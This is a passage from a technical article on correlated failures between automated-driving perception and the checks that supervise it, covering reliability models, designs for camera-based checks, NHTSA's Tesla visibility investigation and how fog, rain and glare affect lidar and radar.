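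Some proponents of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The study was limited because it covered one fairly small problem and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Redundancy still helped in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson combined the programs into groups of three that decided by majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

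In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. The agents wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code compares the number of tests on which at least two programs failed with the number expected if the programs failed independently. There were 426 such tests for Pascal against an expected 6, 424 for Python against 57, and 424 for Rust against 6.

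These results are strong evidence that separate development does not guarantee independent failures. However, they give little information about how large the correlation would be in a car, because all the programs had the same task and received undamaged data. A domain check has a different task from perception, which may reduce the correlation, but fog can damage the data for both components, which may increase it.

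### Why coverage belongs to a pair

The programs in these experiments all did the same task, whereas a domain check supervises another component. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) extends the difficulty-function model to this arrangement, in which a "primary" does the work and a "checker" looks for its failures. Popov and Strigini show that a checker is just as hard to assess as a second version of the primary, because the joint failure rate again includes a covariance. Engineers often regard the checker as less problematic, though, because it can be simpler and has a different specification.

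In their model, the checker receives both the input and the primary's output. A domain check that reads only the camera ignores the output, but the same calculation applies. Let C(x) be the coverage in situation x, the probability of an alarm given that perception is failing there. Then:

P(both fail) = Σ q(x) θ_P(x) (1 − C(x))

When developers measure C(x) separately for each kind of weather, they need to weight the results by each kind's share of perception failures to get the overall coverage. Popov and Strigini warn against weighting by how common the weather is. Check A's coverage is 99% in day fog, 90% in night fog and 40% in glare. Weighted by time, the average is 90.4%, but the true coverage is 64% because more than half of the perception failures happen in glare. Popov and Strigini add that the time-weighted average can be too high or too low, so it is not a safe bound.

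Coverage also depends on which perception system the check supervises. Suppose the carmaker replaces its perception system with one that fails in 10% of day fog, 8% of night fog and 8% of glare. Like the old system, the new one fails in 9.2% of out-of-domain time, and check A still misses what it missed before. But check A's coverage rises from 64% to 92%, because fewer of the failures now happen in glare. A different change to the perception system, such as retraining, could lower coverage in the same way.

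Weather has a similar effect. Suppose the original car moves to a sunnier region, where its out-of-domain time is 50% day fog, 10% night fog and 40% glare. Perception now fails in 22% of that time, and check A's coverage falls to 45% even though the software is unchanged. A supplier who advertises a domain check with "90% coverage" would therefore have to state which perception system and mix of weather that figure applies to. Popov and Strigini write that coverage "cannot even be defined" without assuming a particular primary or a distribution of primaries.

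If the check reads perception's object list, replacing perception also changes the check's input. C(x) may then change too, so measurements made with the old system could be misleading even if developers apply the correct weights.

Popov and Strigini also ask when an artificial test can measure coverage. Exposing a computer to unusually strong radiation produces faults more quickly, but if the mix of particles is realistic, the faults should resemble natural ones and the coverage estimate should also hold in normal operation. Artificial software bugs offer less assurance because they may differ from real ones. Similarly, if synthetic fog makes perception fail in unrealistic ways, a check's coverage in the test may differ greatly from its coverage on the road.

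### A second channel that might be perfect

One way to avoid estimating the covariance is to make the second channel so simple that it may never fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed this idea from the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two systems there can shut down the reactor on its own. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Its probability of failure per demand was required to be no more than one in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and an assessor might reasonably believe that its design contains no faults.

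Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect." A perfect channel never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. Their argument has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
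3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands. If p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on one demand gives no further information about which it is.

Therefore:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

There is no covariance because B's imperfection does not vary from one demand to another. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two urns. One contains all the demands channel A might face, and the other all the programs B's developers might have written. Drawing a difficult demand from the first urn does not affect which program is drawn from the second.

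In practice, assessors do not know p_A and p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, they may suspect that both teams misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes that would defeat both channels. With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of this comes from C and would remain even if the second channel were perfect.

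### Whether a domain check can be perfect

A domain check can fail even when its code is simple and correct. Its last step might be one line that raises an alarm if the measured visibility is below 150 m, and developers could prove that line correct. But a blinded camera can still supply a wrong measurement, which makes the check miss the low visibility.

The whole check is therefore not perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, because their definition covers the complete channel, not only its software. If developers already know of weather in which the check misses, p_B is 1. The bound is then p_A × 1, which gives the check no credit.

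Littlewood and Rushby discuss this problem for aircraft monitors. How well the monitored property matches the real event varies from one demand to another, so the match has to be "measured as reliability, not perfection." In their example, American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor on the Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40° per second as evidence of faulty data. When the aircraft stalled, it actually rolled that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, as specified, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. That was a false alarm, but a domain check can also fail to raise a needed one if its measurement is a poor indicator of the true conditions.

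For a monitor that shares sensors with the system it supervises, Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term, M₁, for failures of the shared parts:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B

Here F_A is the failure rate of the supervised system and P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, both excluding failures that M₁ covers. They consider it likely that M₁ is much smaller than F_A and suggest that good design can keep it small. This is reasonable for a sensor that rarely breaks, but less so for a camera in bad weather. If all of check A's joint failures come from the shared camera, M₁ corresponds to 3.31% of out-of-domain time. Suppose the developers also show that the rest of the check has a 0.1% probability of being imperfect. Even using the full 9.2% for F_A, the second term is less than 0.01%. Proving the software is still worthwhile, but almost all the risk remains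 in M₁, and estimating M₁ requires the same covariance as before.

Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement of perfection. Their "quasi-perfect" channel may fail, but with a probability no higher than some very small number ε. The bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

where p_B is now the probability that the channel is not quasi-perfect. They suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁴ for a reactor that faces 100 demands in its lifetime. This would not rescue any of the three checks in the table, which all miss nearly one moment in ten.

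The argument could work for ODD restrictions that are easier to check than fog. If the ODD forbids driving after sunset, for instance, the check needs only the date, time and approximate position. The check could still receive a wrong time, but darkness and glare would not affect it. Its developers might plausibly argue that the check is close to perfect for this restriction, and treat the visibility limit separately.

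A good monitor is useless if another component suppresses its alarms. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 2005 incident in which an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines because their fuel tanks had run empty, although other tanks still held fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarms unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps, yet the aircraft still classified it as healthy. A carmaker would create a similar weakness by ignoring the domain check's alarms whenever perception reports high confidence.

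### Why a constant fraction suits weather poorly

Engineers who assess redundant hardware often use a simpler method. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, includes the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause shared with the other channel. In a basic version for two identical channels that each fail with probability p:

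P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 0.1% and β is 5%, common causes contribute 0.005% and independent failures about 0.00009%. The main advantage is that engineers need only one extra number, β, which they can estimate by scoring the design on factors such as how well it separates the channels and how much their technology differs.

A constant fraction is a reasonable approximation for two pressure switches in a cabinet whose temperature and humidity hardly change. But with check A, the fraction of perception failures that coincide with a miss is 1% in day fog, 10% in night fog and 60% in glare. The average is 36% in the original mix of weather and 55% in the sunnier region. An engineer who treated 36% as a fixed property of the design would predict a joint failure rate of 7.9% in the sunnier region, where the true rate is 12.1%.

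The beta factor also cannot represent a check that does well exactly where perception does badly. With β = 0, the joint failure rate equals the product of the two separate rates, and at failure rates like these a larger β only increases it, so no value of β gives check C's joint failure rate of 0.24%. The method is also meant for random hardware failures, which do not include failures caused by fog.

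Hughes proposed an alternative for hardware in 1987, which Littlewood and colleagues mention. It divides operation into conditions that stress the components to different degrees, and assumes that they fail independently within each condition. The worked table has the same form, with weather as the source of stress. This method needs more data than a single β, but developers can recalculate the chance of joint failure when the car moves to a different climate.

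### The worst case without any independence

If developers know nothing about how the failures are related, they can still limit the joint risk. Both components can fail together only when perception fails, and only when the check misses, so:

P(both fail) ≤ min(p_P, p_M)

The limit for all three checks is 9.2%, reached when every perception failure coincides with a miss. Real components can reach this worst case. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the forgotten 180° angle made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of those tests.

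Applying the same limit to each kind of weather gives a tighter result. In glare, check C never misses, so it and perception cannot fail together. Some cases also have a lower limit. Perception fails in 50% of glare and check A misses 60% of it. These add up to 110%, so both must fail in at least 10% of glare. The following table shows the joint failure rates compatible with the original figures.

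| | Lowest possible | If independent within each kind of weather | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check A | 1.0% | 3.31% | 8.6% |
| Check B | 0% | 0.88% | 5.0% |
| Check C | 0% | 0.24% | 1.8% |

The highest possible rate for check C is lower than the rate for check A if the failures are independent. So if the individual rates are right, a developer could prefer check C without knowing how the failures are related within each kind of weather.

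Those rates are hardest to establish in rare conditions. If check C's 0% miss rate in glare came from only 30 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, using a standard 95% confidence limit. At that rate, the joint failure rate under independence would triple to about 0.7%, and the worst case would rise to about 2.8%.

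## Checks that read the driving cameras

What a real domain check computes from the image largely determines whether it behaves like check A or check C. Fog can strengthen the signal one check uses and erase the signal another uses, even when both read the same frame. Engineers have designed checks that measure lost contrast, classify the weather, look for unusual signals inside a network, compare several networks, or predict when perception will make an error.

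### Measuring visibility from contrast

The first kind of check uses the contrast law directly. In the highway system, it would work as follows:

1. Find two lane markings ahead and work out their distances, d₁ and d₂, from the camera's height and angle.
2. For each marking, subtract the brightness of the asphalt beside it from the brightness of the paint.
3. Divide the farther difference by the nearer one to get a ratio, r.
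4. Calculate the visibility, V = ln(20) × (d₂ − d₁) / ln(1/r), and raise an alarm if it is below 150 m.

With markings 30 m and 60 m ahead, a ratio of 0.47 gives a visibility of about 120 m. Thicker fog lowers the ratio, which makes the signal stronger, until the farther marking disappears and the ratio can't be computed. If the software then skips the frame or keeps its last good reading, the check will give no warning in the densest fog. Treating a missing reading as an alarm avoids this, but causes false alarms wherever the road has no markings.

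The calculation also assumes that both markings are equally white. If the nearer one has lost a fifth of its contrast to wear, then in fog with a visibility of 120 m the ratio rises from 0.47 to 0.59, and the check measures 171 m and misses the fog. If the farther marking is the worn one, the check measures a true visibility of 200 m as 134 m and raises a false alarm. The software can avoid both errors by following a single marking as the car approaches it, because the paint is then the same in both readings, but at 30 m/s the car takes a second to get from 60 m to 30 m away.

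Rain can produce similar errors. A drop on the windshield that blurs the nearer marking raises the ratio and makes the air seem clearer than it is. Water on the road also changes how bright the asphalt looks.

Glare may or may not trigger the check, depending on where it falls. If a low sun saturates the pixels around the farther marking, paint and asphalt both reach the maximum value and their difference is zero. The check then falsely detects extremely dense fog and raises an alarm, which is still useful. If the glare falls just beside the markings, the ratio hardly changes and the check raises no alarm, even though a person in the bright patch is invisible to the camera.

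The same formula can fail at night in clear air. Light from a headlight weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so a marking at 60 m receives about a quarter of the light that reaches one at 30 m. The formula converts a ratio of 0.25 to a visibility of 65 m. Unless the software corrects for the headlights, it will report thick fog on every clear night, and its developers will have to switch it off or make it much less sensitive.

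### Classifying the weather

A weather classifier is a neural network that sorts whole images into categories such as clear, rain and fog. Developers train it on images that people have labelled. For each new image, it produces one score per category. A standard function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 3 for clear, 1 for rain and 2 for fog become 67%, 9% and 24%. The check raises an alarm if the probability of a forbidden category exceeds a threshold.

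Unlike the contrast calculation, this method doesn't need lane markings. It can use any visual feature that accompanied fog in the training images, such as a pale horizon, weak colours or halos around lamps. However, a classifier could correctly recognise fog at both 300 m and 100 m of visibility, so the car couldn't use that result to decide whether visibility was below its ODD limit of 150 m. To solve this, developers would need training images labelled with measured visibility.

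A classifier's softmax probabilities always add up to 100%, even when none of its categories fits the image. If it has no category for glare, it must still assign an image with a low sun to one of the others, and "clear" is a likely choice because the sky is blue and the shadows are sharp. It might label airborne dust as fog, which would be a harmless mistake. Rain that streaks the windshield is easier to recognise than a brief cloud of spray from a truck, which may look like fog in one frame and clear weather in the next.

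Drivers dislike false alarms, so developers may raise a classifier's threshold after deployment. This can reduce coverage much more than the overall detection rate suggests. For example, a hypothetical test set might contain 900 images with dense fog and 100 with glare, with perception failing on 2% of the fog images and 50% of the glare images.

| | Fog detected | Glare detected | All images detected | Coverage |
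|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 99% | 70% | 96% | 78% |
| Higher threshold | 98% | 30% | 91% | 48% |

The overall detection rate falls by only five percentage points, but coverage falls by 30 because most perception failures are in the glare images. (The figures assume that detection and perception failures are independent within each condition.)

### Looking for unusual signals inside a network

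Developers cannot label every kind of bad weather in advance. An anomaly detector instead needs only examples of normal driving. A common version uses the perception network's features, which are the numbers that one of its internal layers produces for each image. Developers record these features for many images from inside the ODD and calculate their mean, m, and their covariance matrix, S, which describes how much the features vary and which ones tend to rise and fall together. For a new image with features z, the check calculates:

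D² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, D also increases when the combination of values is unusual. For example, the brightness of the sky and the strength of shadows might have a correlation of 0.9 because both are high on sunny days. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above their means, D² is 2.4. If the sky is equally bright but the shadows are 1.5 standard deviations weaker than usual, D² is 45. A check with a threshold of 9.2 on D² would flag only the second image. If both features follow bell curves, that threshold would produce false alarms on 1% of normal images.

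Whether fog produces an unusual combination of feature values depends on what the network has learned to represent. A vehicle detector needs features that respond to vehicles, and when fog hides every distant vehicle, those features may take the same values as on an empty road. Adding foggy images to the training data to improve detection in fog can make the check less effective, because the network may learn features that hardly change when fog appears. This removes evidence from any check that reads those features.

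In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, a check on signals inside the network caught only 21% to 27% of the foggy images that the detector got wrong, while a simple check on brightness, colour and edges caught up to 96%. Both figures measure coverage, because they count only the images on which perception failed. The experiment tested one detector with one kind of synthetic fog, which may not represent a car on a highway, so it does not show that image statistics are always better.

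Averaging a feature over the whole image can hide local glare, just as averaging brightness can. Scoring each part of the image separately would avoid this. Raindrops also affect only parts of the image, but they move, and a network trained on wet roads may treat them as normal.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* criticises methods that monitor a network's layers because they need access to its internals and don't account for how it changes when developers retrain it. After retraining, the old mean and covariance describe features that the network no longer produces, so the developers would have to recalculate both and test the check again.

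### Comparing several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that do the same task. Developers might train five vehicle detectors from different random starting points, run all five on every image, and raise an alarm when their outputs differ. The idea is that the networks' outputs tend to match on familiar images and differ on unfamiliar ones.

As fog thickens, however, disagreement among the networks can rise and then fall. In thin fog, some networks may find a distant car while others miss it. In dense fog, the image contains almost no trace of the car, so all five may report an empty road, in which case the check measures no disagreement.

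A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each network has the same probability p of finding a particular car, and their errors are independent for a given image. One of the five drives the vehicle. If it misses the car, the check can notice only if at least one of the other four finds it, so:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

| Chance that each network finds the car | Driving network misses | Coverage | All five miss |
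|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 99.99% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 3% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% | 77% |
| 1% | 99% | 4% | 95% |

Coverage is almost perfect while perception works well but falls to almost zero once perception fails most of the time. The signal from the contrast measurement instead grows as the fog thickens. Glare can have the same effect as dense fog if it saturates the pixels that contain the car. Drops on the windshield may produce more disagreement, because small changes in blur can push one network over its detection threshold but not another.

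The table's coverage figures are also optimistic. Networks trained on the same images are likely to share blind spots, as the student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. The alarm rule is also too sensitive for practical use, because the five networks would disagree about 41% of the time even when each has a 90% chance of finding the car. If the rule instead requires two of the other four networks to find the missed car, coverage at p = 5% drops from 19% to 1.4%.

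An ensemble could still be useful as one part of a domain check, because it may detect errors unrelated to weather, such as those caused by a strangely shaped trailer. But a high score in clear conditions is little evidence of how well it detects errors in fog.

### Predicting perception errors

The last approach targets coverage directly. Developers run the perception network on images whose correct answers they know and record its mistakes. They then train a second model to predict those mistakes from information available while driving.

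In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the second model learns groups of similar conditions instead of a single opaque score. One example of a group has the centre "clear, city street, daytime, 0.67," where the last number measures image contrast. The perception network is reliable in that group, so the model predicts no error. An image can belong to a group to a greater or lesser degree. If it lies at distance a from the centre, its degree of membership is:

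1 / (1 + a²/s²)

Here, s measures the group's spread. An image at the centre has a membership of 1, and one at distance s has a membership of 0.5. Each group has a rule that predicts whether perception will make an error. The model can update its groups when new data arrive or when developers retrain the perception network.

People can inspect these groups, which is an advantage over an unexplained anomaly score. A safety engineer could see that the network is unreliable on city streets at night when contrast is low, and restrict the ODD accordingly. But the prediction can only be as good as the description of the scene. A person in grey clothes and a person in a yellow jacket may appear under the same weather, time of day and contrast, and the same is true of two images that differ only in whether the sun directly above the lane is dazzling the camera.

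The error prediction also needs a description of the weather. In a dataset, human annotators can supply the word "foggy." A moving car would need a sensor or a weather classifier, and if that classifier reads the driving camera, its mistakes will carry over into the error prediction.

For each group, the method estimates perception's error rate as the share of images on which perception failed, plus a margin for sampling error. With n images and an observed error rate γ, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(γ(1 − γ)/n). If perception failed on 20 of 400 images, the estimate is 5% plus a margin of 2.1 percentage points. This approximation breaks down when a group contains only a few images and perception did not fail on any of them, because the margin is then zero.

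In a test on recorded driving data, the monitor improved safety (the absence of hazardous situations) more than existing monitors did while keeping the system available (able to complete its mission). These measures are useful for a whole vehicle, but they average over the dataset's mix of conditions, so they do not show how often the monitor would catch a perception failure in fog or glare. The runway experiment's results, by contrast, include this rate for each density of fog.

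### Tesla's degradation detection

Experiments like these use images that researchers selected or altered, whereas a US investigation of Tesla concerns what a camera-based check did on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to watch the road and remain ready to take over. This makes it a driver assistance system, unlike the automated driving system in the highway example. Its software includes what the regulator calls the degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when visibility through the cameras is too poor and warn the driver. This system does nearly the same job as a domain check, except that the driver has to provide the safe response.

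Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and moved to a camera-only design. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), published by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla developed the degradation detection system as part of this change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. The cars therefore relied on the same cameras for perception and for detecting when perception was degraded.

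NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 into four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. In November, the agency asked Tesla about FSD's ability to perform in such conditions in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

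By March 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one on 28 November 2023. It had also shifted its focus from the driving software as a whole to the degradation check. In 2024 it described a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react to poor visibility. By 2026 it was describing a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

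On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* describes this as the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. An engineering analysis gathers evidence about the alleged defect but does not establish that it exists.

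### What happened in the crashes

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar environments, in which the system either missed the problem or gave a warning that left the driver too little time. Every one of these crashes also involved a vehicle ahead that FSD had never detected, or had detected and then lost.

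Those additional crashes are examples of the joint failure that the difficulty-function model describes. Perception lost a vehicle, and the check did not give a useful warning. Glare or dust is an obvious possible cause of both failures, but the failure could also have cascaded from perception to the check if the check relied on perception's output.

The agency does not publish how many seconds before impact the late alerts came. As a rough estimate, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop from 30 m/s, so the alert has to come at least four seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. An alert two seconds before impact would leave this driver only half a second of braking.

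The nine crashes also cannot be used to calculate coverage, because there is generally no crash report when the system warns a driver in time. Nine crashes could result from a check that caught 990 of 1,000 perception failures, if nine of the ten it missed ended in a crash, or from a check that caught only one of ten, if all nine misses ended in a crash. Coverage would be 99% in the first case and 10% in the second. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

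Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) reports that the three crashes "would not have occurred," which is a stronger claim than the regulator's documents make, because an earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it.

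Even on Tesla's estimate, the update would apparently have made no difference in the other six crashes. Generalizing this to a success rate of one in three is risky. Even if the nine crashes were a random sample, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 70%. Tesla may also have used some of the crashes to design the update, in which case testing it on them would overstate its effect. NHTSA is concerned about the system both as first deployed and after the update. It is examining six more recent incidents that may be related, which could provide a better test if the cars involved had the new version.

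### Tesla's position

Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) transcribes a call in which an analyst asked how Tesla would deal with sun glare, fog and dust. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that glare "does not blind the camera." He said that an ordinary camera passes its data through an image signal processor, which makes a picture taken towards the sun look washed out, but that Tesla's software bypasses this processor and uses what he called direct photon counting. He said that a car can therefore drive almost straight at the sun, and that in fog the system probably sees slightly better than the average person.

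Part of this explanation is plausible, since processing can discard small differences in brightness that perception or the check could have used. But bypassing the processor does not recover information that was lost earlier. Each pixel saturates after collecting a limited amount of light, and fog reduces contrast and a dirty windshield scatters sunlight before the light reaches the lens. Musk's answer included no measurements of how much photon counting helps in practice.

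His comparison with human drivers also doesn't show how well the check works. A camera could see slightly better than a person in fog and still miss a stopped car at 100 m, and the driver needs to know when such a miss is likely.

Tesla can also point out that the driver is responsible for watching the road. An attentive person may notice fog without any alert and slow down. The driver is thus a second channel, with a different sensor, that processes the scene differently. But fog and a low sun also affect human eyes, so this channel is not independent either. And if the driver can see the vehicle ahead but the camera cannot, the driver may reasonably expect the car to brake and discover only at the last moment that it will not.

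In its July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had inhibited FSD or that they were responsible for intervening. It asks Tesla to explain several public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions." Drivers who believe such statements may supervise least carefully when the cameras are most impaired. On the 2025 call, Musk described the car as "very insistent" that drivers pay attention, but said that Tesla would gradually relax this.

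Tesla also claims "equivalent or superior safety performance" for FSD, on measures that include collision rates, in *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators. A low overall collision rate would be an important benefit, but it could coexist with poor coverage in glare because glare and fog make up a small share of driving.

### The questions of July 2026

Several of the 24 requests in NHTSA's July letter concern the design choices that distinguish the camera-based checks above. For two components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker," NHTSA asks for the sizes of the training, validation and test datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and the classification thresholds. These requests suggest that both components are trained classifiers, although the letter does not describe how they work.

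The agency also asks for each component's counts of true and false positives and negatives. If Tesla labelled the images only by weather, the agency could not calculate coverage from these counts, because it would also need to know which images perception failed on.

Of the four ways a check can fail that an earlier section described, the public record supports only the late alarm, and even there it does not reveal the cause. The July requests could help to distinguish the others:

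- **Indistinguishable data.** NHTSA asks which conditions the system cannot recognise. An admission that it cannot recognise thin dust, for example, would still leave two explanations. The camera data might not contain enough evidence of dust, or Tesla might have trained the classifier on too few examples.
- **A threshold that is too high.** The agency asks for every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they caused. It also asks what these changes did to the rate of missed detections. If Tesla made the check less sensitive, the answer could resemble the invented example in which coverage fell from 78% to 48%.
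- **Dependence on perception's output.** Tesla has to describe the logic that detects and classifies poor visibility. This could show whether the check reads the original image, features inside the driving network or the list of detected objects.

NHTSA asks Tesla to report separately how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert the system disengages. A slow classifier and a deliberate waiting period before the alert could both make the warning late, but they would need different fixes.

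A driver can also miss a warning when the check has worked. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A driver looking away from the screen could miss a silent yellow message, and a crash that followed would not be evidence that detection failed. For each crash, NHTSA therefore requests the number and type of visibility alerts, including any that the driver could not see, and the time between the last alert and the crash.

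Photon counting could also have complicated the check, because a classifier trained on processed images may behave differently on the sensor's raw measurements. The agency asks whether Tesla adjusted the failsafe thresholds for the change, and whether each car in the nine crashes had photon counting at the time. If some did, their crashes would be direct evidence of how well photon counting works in glare.

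In one request, NHTSA asks for the test records, data and internal communications behind "Radar Saves Us," an internal Tesla document that the company had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to design changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only design. Its contents are not public. Electrek infers from the title that it almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss, but a title is weak evidence of a document's findings or the quality of its tests. The same article quotes messages in which Musk said that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice, and that ordinary radar made the combined system worse.

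Tesla's answers may not settle these questions publicly. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's first response confidential permanently, on the grounds that competitors could use them. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) makes a similar request for data on eight incidents. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that another response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it.

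Tesla's answers to the July requests were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us," the individual crashes and false-positive tuning. The August deadline remained for the rest, including those on the failsafe classifiers and the detection logic. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public version of the answers, no recall and no decision to close the case.

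## Whether lidar and radar fail separately from cameras

A carmaker can try to avoid common-cause failures by adding a sensor that works on a different physical principle. A camera collects light from the sun, the sky and lamps. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, and an automotive radar does something similar with radio waves about 4 mm long. A thermal camera records infrared radiation from warm objects such as people, engines and roads. All three can detect things that an ordinary camera misses, but some weather degrades several sensors at once. For example, lidar fails largely independently of a camera in glare, but much less so in dense fog.

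### Why fog stops a laser but not a radar

Particles scatter radiation strongly when they are about as large as its wavelength or larger. Most fog droplets are between a few micrometres and a few tens of micrometres across. Visible light has a wavelength of about 0.5 µm, and most automotive lidars use 0.9 or 1.5 µm, so fog scatters both to a similar degree. A radar's wavelength is hundreds of times the width of a droplet, so its waves pass through fog almost undisturbed.

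Suppose the highway system drives into fog with a visibility of 50 m, and a stopped car is 50 m ahead. By the definition of visibility, the car keeps about 5% of its contrast in the camera image. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, represent this with the factor exp(−2σr), where r is the distance to the object. If the extinction coefficient σ is the same as for visible light, the return falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of its strength in clear air. (With the 2% threshold that they use to define visibility, the two figures would be 2% and 0.04%.)

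The lidar can pick out very weak pulses, whereas the camera has to find a faint difference within a bright haze, so the lidar is not 20 times worse than the camera. In clear air, the return from a surface that fills the laser spot falls with the square of the distance, so a return 400 times weaker is what the lidar would receive from the same surface 1 km away. If the lidar can detect that surface at up to 300 m in clear air, it can detect it at only about 36 m in this fog. The stopped car is beyond that range, and the highway system needs 75 m to brake.

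Engineers express such losses in decibels (dB), where a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the signal. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, light loses about 260 dB per kilometre. Fog this thick typically contains about half a gram of water per cubic metre, for which the standard model of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) gives a loss of about 1.6 dB per kilometre for a 77 GHz radar at 10 °C. The radar return from the stopped car keeps 96% of its strength. The camera and lidar can therefore fail together in fog that barely affects the radar.

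Thermal cameras use wavelengths of about 8 to 14 µm, close to the size of fog droplets. In fog made of very small droplets, a thermal camera may detect a person much farther away than an ordinary camera can. Larger droplets remove most of that advantage, so a carmaker can't assume that the thermal camera will work whenever the ordinary one fails.

### How rain, glare and dust change the pattern

Raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, which is large enough to scatter radar waves as well as light. For rain, Possenti and colleagues use an ITU formula in which the loss per kilometre is k × R^α, where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. The ITU's coefficients at 77 GHz are about k = 1.13 and α = 0.72. Its coefficients for light, which come from measurements in France, are k = 1.076 and α = 0.67. The following table gives the share of the signal that remains for an object 50 m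 away, calculated from these figures.

| | Camera contrast | Lidar return | Radar return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, 50 m visibility | 5% | 0.25% | 96% |
| Rain, 16 mm per hour | 92% | 85% | 83% |
| Rain, 98 mm per hour | 77% | 59% | 50% |

In the heavier rain, the radar loses slightly more than the lidar, so its advantage in fog is weak evidence of how it will perform in a cloudburst. The losses also grow with distance, and at 150 m the same rain leaves only about 12% of the radar return.

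These figures cover only the air between the sensor and the object, but water on the car can matter more. Drops on the windshield blur the camera image, and a film of water on the radome, the cover in front of a radar antenna, weakens the signal on its way out and back. Spray from a truck can wet every sensor at the front of the car within a second or two.

Adding almost any other type of sensor to a camera helps in glare because low sun, unlike fog, mainly affects ordinary cameras. Glare can saturate a camera's pixels but doesn't affect radar. Sunlight adds some noise to a lidar's detector, but the lidar limits this by supplying its own light and measuring only a narrow band of wavelengths. Thermal cameras are also much less sensitive to the sun than ordinary ones.

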